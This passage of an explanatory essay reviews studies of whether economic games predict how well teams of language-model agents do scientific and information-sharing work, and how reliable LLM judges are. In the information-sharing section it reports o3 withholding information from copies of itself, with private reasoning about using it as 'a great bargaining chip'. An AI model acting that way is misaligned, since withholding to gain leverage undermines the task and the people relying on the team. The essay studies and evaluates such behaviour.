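| All ten choose 10 | 10 each |
| Nine choose 10, one chooses 3 | −4 for each of the nine, 3 for the other |
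| All ten choose 3 | 3 each |

Nobody gains by choosing a lower effort than the others, since a player who drops from 10 to 3 while the rest stay at 10 gets 3 instead of 10. But players have to trust each other, because anyone who expects a low effort from somebody else should choose a low effort too. Groups of people usually end up at around 3 or 4.

O-Ring takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200, at a cost of 1 per unit, and uses them to do good work. A player's quality is the withdrawal divided by 10, and a group's output is

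output = 1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (the five members' qualities multiplied together)

If both groups produce at least 50, every player gets 20. Otherwise nobody gets anything, and the players still pay for what they withdrew.

| Everyone withdraws | Output of each group | Payoff per player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best common choice is 6. Withdrawing less ruins the project, and withdrawing more is wasteful.

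In two of the other games, players take tokens from a common pool that grows if they leave it alone. In one of the two, they can also fine members of their own group. In Collective Risk, players must jointly contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. In Public Goods, they divide tokens between themselves, their group and everyone. A model's *cooperative profile* is its average choice in each of the six games.

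### From games to reports

In the scientific work, one team describes a dataset, a second models it, a third evaluates the model and a fourth writes the report. Each team has two or three agents, and they all share one budget. The datasets are synthetic, so the true patterns are known. In the ecology task, for example, the report should identify the number of species and detect a sudden change in their populations.

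A model's average over 50 or so games is only an estimate of how it usually plays. Noise in a predictor tends to make its effect look smaller than it is, so Kumar and colleagues used a measurement-error model, which has two linked parts:

observed average in a game = true tendency + sampling noise

report score = baseline + (effect × true tendency, summed over the six games) + controls + other variation

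The first part pulls noisy averages towards the average for all the models and leaves precise ones almost unchanged. The second part estimates how much each tendency adds to the report's score. The controls include the task, the budget, the model's size, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

The table shows how much a report's score changes when a tendency rises by one standard deviation. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets contain 95% intervals. "Quality" covers the rigour and presentation of the analysis, and "completeness" covers whether the report has all its sections.

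| Higher value in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 [0.008, 0.030] | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-Ring: withdrawal | −0.023 [−0.028, −0.017] | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: extraction | −0.065 [−0.082, −0.047] | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with fines: extraction | +0.020 [0.001, 0.039] | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective Risk: contribution | +0.002 [0.001, 0.003] | +0.013 | −0.023 |
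| Public Goods: contribution to group | −0.052 [−0.070, −0.034] | +0.151 | −0.268 |

As one would hope, models that put more effort into Weakest-Link wrote more accurate reports, and models that took more from the common pool wrote less accurate ones. But models that gave more to their group in Public Goods also wrote less accurate reports. The effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in Weakest-Link effort is associated with a 0.019 increase in accuracy, while switching from the sensor task to the biomarker task lowers accuracy by 0.086.

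### Why the effects are hard to trust

An earlier version of the study found, across 34 models, that greater Weakest-Link effort predicted better reports on all three measures, including completeness, where the effect was +0.150 (interval 0.079 to 0.218). In the current version, the effect on completeness is −0.096 (interval −0.146 to −0.045). The current version adds models, runs and a control for mathematical ability, and any of these could have changed the result, but an effect that reverses this easily isn't a sound basis for choosing a model.

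The intervals are probably much too narrow. The regression uses 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, but a model's game behaviour is the same in all of its combinations, so there are effectively only 41 cases for estimating eleven effects (six games and five controls that describe the model). The published equation also has no term for other differences between models. If a model writes bad reports because it handles the software tools badly, the regression counts each one as new evidence about the games.

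There is also a problem with the two common-pool games, whose effects on quality are +0.651 and −0.520, which are enormous on a scale from 0 to 1. Both games measure extraction, so most models probably behave similarly in them, and the regression then estimates their separate effects from small differences between the two. A model that extracts one standard deviation more in both would gain only 0.131 in quality. Kumar and colleagues take the contrast to mean that responsiveness to punishment matters, but it could easily be an artefact of using two nearly identical predictors.

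O-Ring withdrawal is the most consistent predictor, with a negative effect on all three measures in both versions. Kumar and colleagues describe the models that do badly as withdrawing from joint work, but in this game players contribute by withdrawing units. Increasing a withdrawal from 3 to 6 helps the group, while increasing it from 6 to 9 wastes resources, so the average withdrawal doesn't show how cooperative a model is unless one also knows whether it is above or below 6.

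High effort in Weakest-Link is also ambiguous. Several small models chose efforts of 9.9 or 10, but they also extracted almost everything they could from the common pool and contributed about 9 tokens a round in Collective Risk, where a fair share is 1. They seem to have just picked large numbers. The standard Weakest-Link prompt also states that everyone does best if all players choose 10, so the game partly measures whether a model acts on that information.

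Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect when they prompted some agents to reason about what others were thinking. This moved play in the games slightly closer to the best joint outcome but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of reports. The shift was small, so this is only weak evidence that more cooperative play wouldn't improve the reports.

### A language model scored the reports

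GPT-5.4-mini rated accuracy in this study. It was given the report and the true facts about the dataset, and it rated accuracy, quality and completeness from 1 to 5 in a single reply. Behaviour in the games therefore predicts a language model's rating rather than an outcome measured by a program.

This is a better use of a judge than asking how well a team cooperated, because the question is narrower and the judge has the answer key. In experiments by Guerra and colleagues, having the answer key helped judges separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Even so, accuracy was the least reliable of the three ratings. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy scores correlated at only 0.59 with those of a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.88 for quality. Two experts who rated 50 reports agreed on accuracy with a kappa of 0.54, and GPT-5.4-mini's ratings differed from the human ratings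 by an average of 0.76 points.

When the 1–5 ratings are rescaled to 0–1, that is an error of 0.19, ten times the effect of Weakest-Link effort. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of reports, but a bias for or against a model's writing style would not. Since the datasets are synthetic, a program could check some findings directly, such as the number of species, which would show whether the games also predict how often teams get those findings right.

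### The prompt test and the savings

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the prompts affected play. The effect was +0.007 on a scale where 0 is the best joint outcome and 1 is selfish play, with an interval that touches zero. But they say they changed only one phrase, from "Now make your decision" to "Please make your decision now". This is a much smaller change than the synonyms and rewritten explanations that Kwon and colleagues tried on GPT-3. Kumar and colleagues' appendix includes prompts with completely rewritten rules, and if the test used those, the result is more impressive than the description suggests.

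Kumar and colleagues report that the games were a median of 67 times faster than the scientific work and used 38 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). A usable profile probably saves less than that. One pass through all six games took about 1.5 minutes, and one run of the scientific work took 10.4 minutes, only about seven times as long. They found that a reliable estimate needs about 20 simulations. If each pass plays every game once, 20 passes take half an hour, about as long as three runs of the real task. A developer would also need several runs to assess a team on the real task, so the games are still faster, but three real runs might well be more informative.

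### When helping costs nothing

Picking the most capable model is the obvious alternative to having models play games, but Yadav and colleagues found that capability only weakly predicted team performance. In their environment, ten copies of a model can send each other information without penalty. Across eight models, the correlation between results and Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.16. The weaker o3-mini, for example, finished three times as many jobs as o3.

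With eight models, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive relationship, a strong negative one or none. The study does show that a more capable model can do much worse than a less capable one, because o3 and o3-mini differ by far more than chance would explain.

To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues compared two kinds of run. In one, a program made the requests, which tested whether agents reply. In the other, the program gave the replies, which tested whether agents can ask and submit. They also tried listing the best steps in the prompt (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) and paying agents $1,000, a tenth of a job's value, for each piece of information they sent. The table gives finished jobs as a percentage of the perfectly cooperative team's total.

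| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Steps listed | Payment for sending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
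| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear case of inability. It did well when a program made its requests, but badly when it had to make them itself, even when replies were guaranteed.

The evidence that o3 was unwilling is also good. It did almost perfectly when it didn't need replies from other copies, and payment nearly tripled its output. Each agent wrote private thoughts before acting, and 39% of o3's contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such thoughts.

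Yadav and colleagues give the same diagnosis for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, but it is much less convincing for these models. Both did worse with automated requests than in ordinary play, and a model that is merely unwilling to share shouldn't lose output because others ask more often. When requests were automated, o3-mini still answered 77% of them, but it submitted only 61% of the jobs for which it had all the information, down from 95%. It may have been overwhelmed by the number of requests. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained withholding language. GPT-5-mini gained more from the list of steps than from payment, whereas payment should have helped more if its main problem were motivation.

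A third intervention hid the other agents' earnings, along with public system messages and each agent's own past thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, but only to 25 jobs of a possible 204. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, though its results varied so much that this could be chance. Because three things changed at once, it is hard to tell whether any effect came from less competition or a shorter prompt.

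### Working alone and in pairs

Yadav and colleagues did not measure how well each model would do the same work alone. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed a task that includes a measure of solo performance. They tested 32 models on small mazes under three conditions. In the first, a model worked alone with the whole map. In the second, it worked alone with two copies of the map, each with a different half of the squares hidden. In the third, it worked with another copy of itself, each partner saw only one of the two incomplete maps, and both had to agree on every move.

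The second condition matters because combining two incomplete maps is difficult even without a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two incomplete maps than with one complete one. Nearly all of them did worse again when they had to work with a partner. GPT-4.1 read the conversations and extracted the agreed route, but a program checked the route against the real maze, so the result depended little on a model's opinion.

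Many failures had causes other than unwillingness to cooperate. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave each square's coordinates as row then column, but the second read them in the opposite order. Neither noticed the mismatch initially because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. A judge could rate both copies as polite, clear and helpful even though they were discussing different squares.

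The order of speaking also affected performance. On a measure where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 tended to open by spelling out a coordinate system, but when it spoke second it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models that then did the rest of the maze together.

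These results cast doubt on any prediction based on one model's profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, which games between identical copies wouldn't reveal. o3 was one of the better partners in the mazes but one of the worst in the information-sharing task. This is probably because neither agent can succeed in a maze unless both do, whereas in the other task each agent had its own earnings and gained nothing by replying. A short test probably predicts team performance only when its incentives resemble those of the real work. Even a perfect measure of cooperation might predict very little when one agent can do the whole job, as in the open kitchens of Overcooked.

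### Games compared with judgments

Economic games are most efficient when a developer has many models to screen, because each model plays once and its profile can be used for any number of planned teams. If the teams have already run, judging them takes only one more model call per trace. If a program can measure the outcome, a few trial runs may make both the games and the judge unnecessary.

A game score doesn't depend on the choice of judge, while Han and Kim found that changing the judge can reorder whole rankings. The score is therefore fairly stable, but its relationship to team performance is less so, since the link between Weakest-Link effort and complete reports changed direction between two versions of the same study. Performance can also depend on the length of the test. DeepSeek-R1 finished 76% as many jobs as the perfect team over ten rounds, 46% over twenty and 68% over thirty.

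The biggest difference between a profile and a judge is in what each can explain. A profile is the same for every run by a given model, so it can't distinguish a team's good runs from its bad ones, identify the agent that made a mistake or serve as a reward for a particular attempt. A judge can be used for all three, though it may not succeed. Automating half of the exchange reveals more than either about why a model fails, because it changes what happens instead of interpreting it.

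Games and judges also seem to measure different things. Kumar and colleagues counted cooperative and self-interested words in their scientific teams' discussions and found no significant link with how cooperatively the models had played the games. Cooperative terms appeared about 22 times per thousand words and self-interested ones about 0.2 times. Nearly every team sounded cooperative, so a judge that relied on tone would have had little basis for telling the teams apart. Using the discussions and report scores from these runs, researchers could have a judge rate each team's cooperation and test whether the judge's ratings or the game results better predict findings that a program can check.
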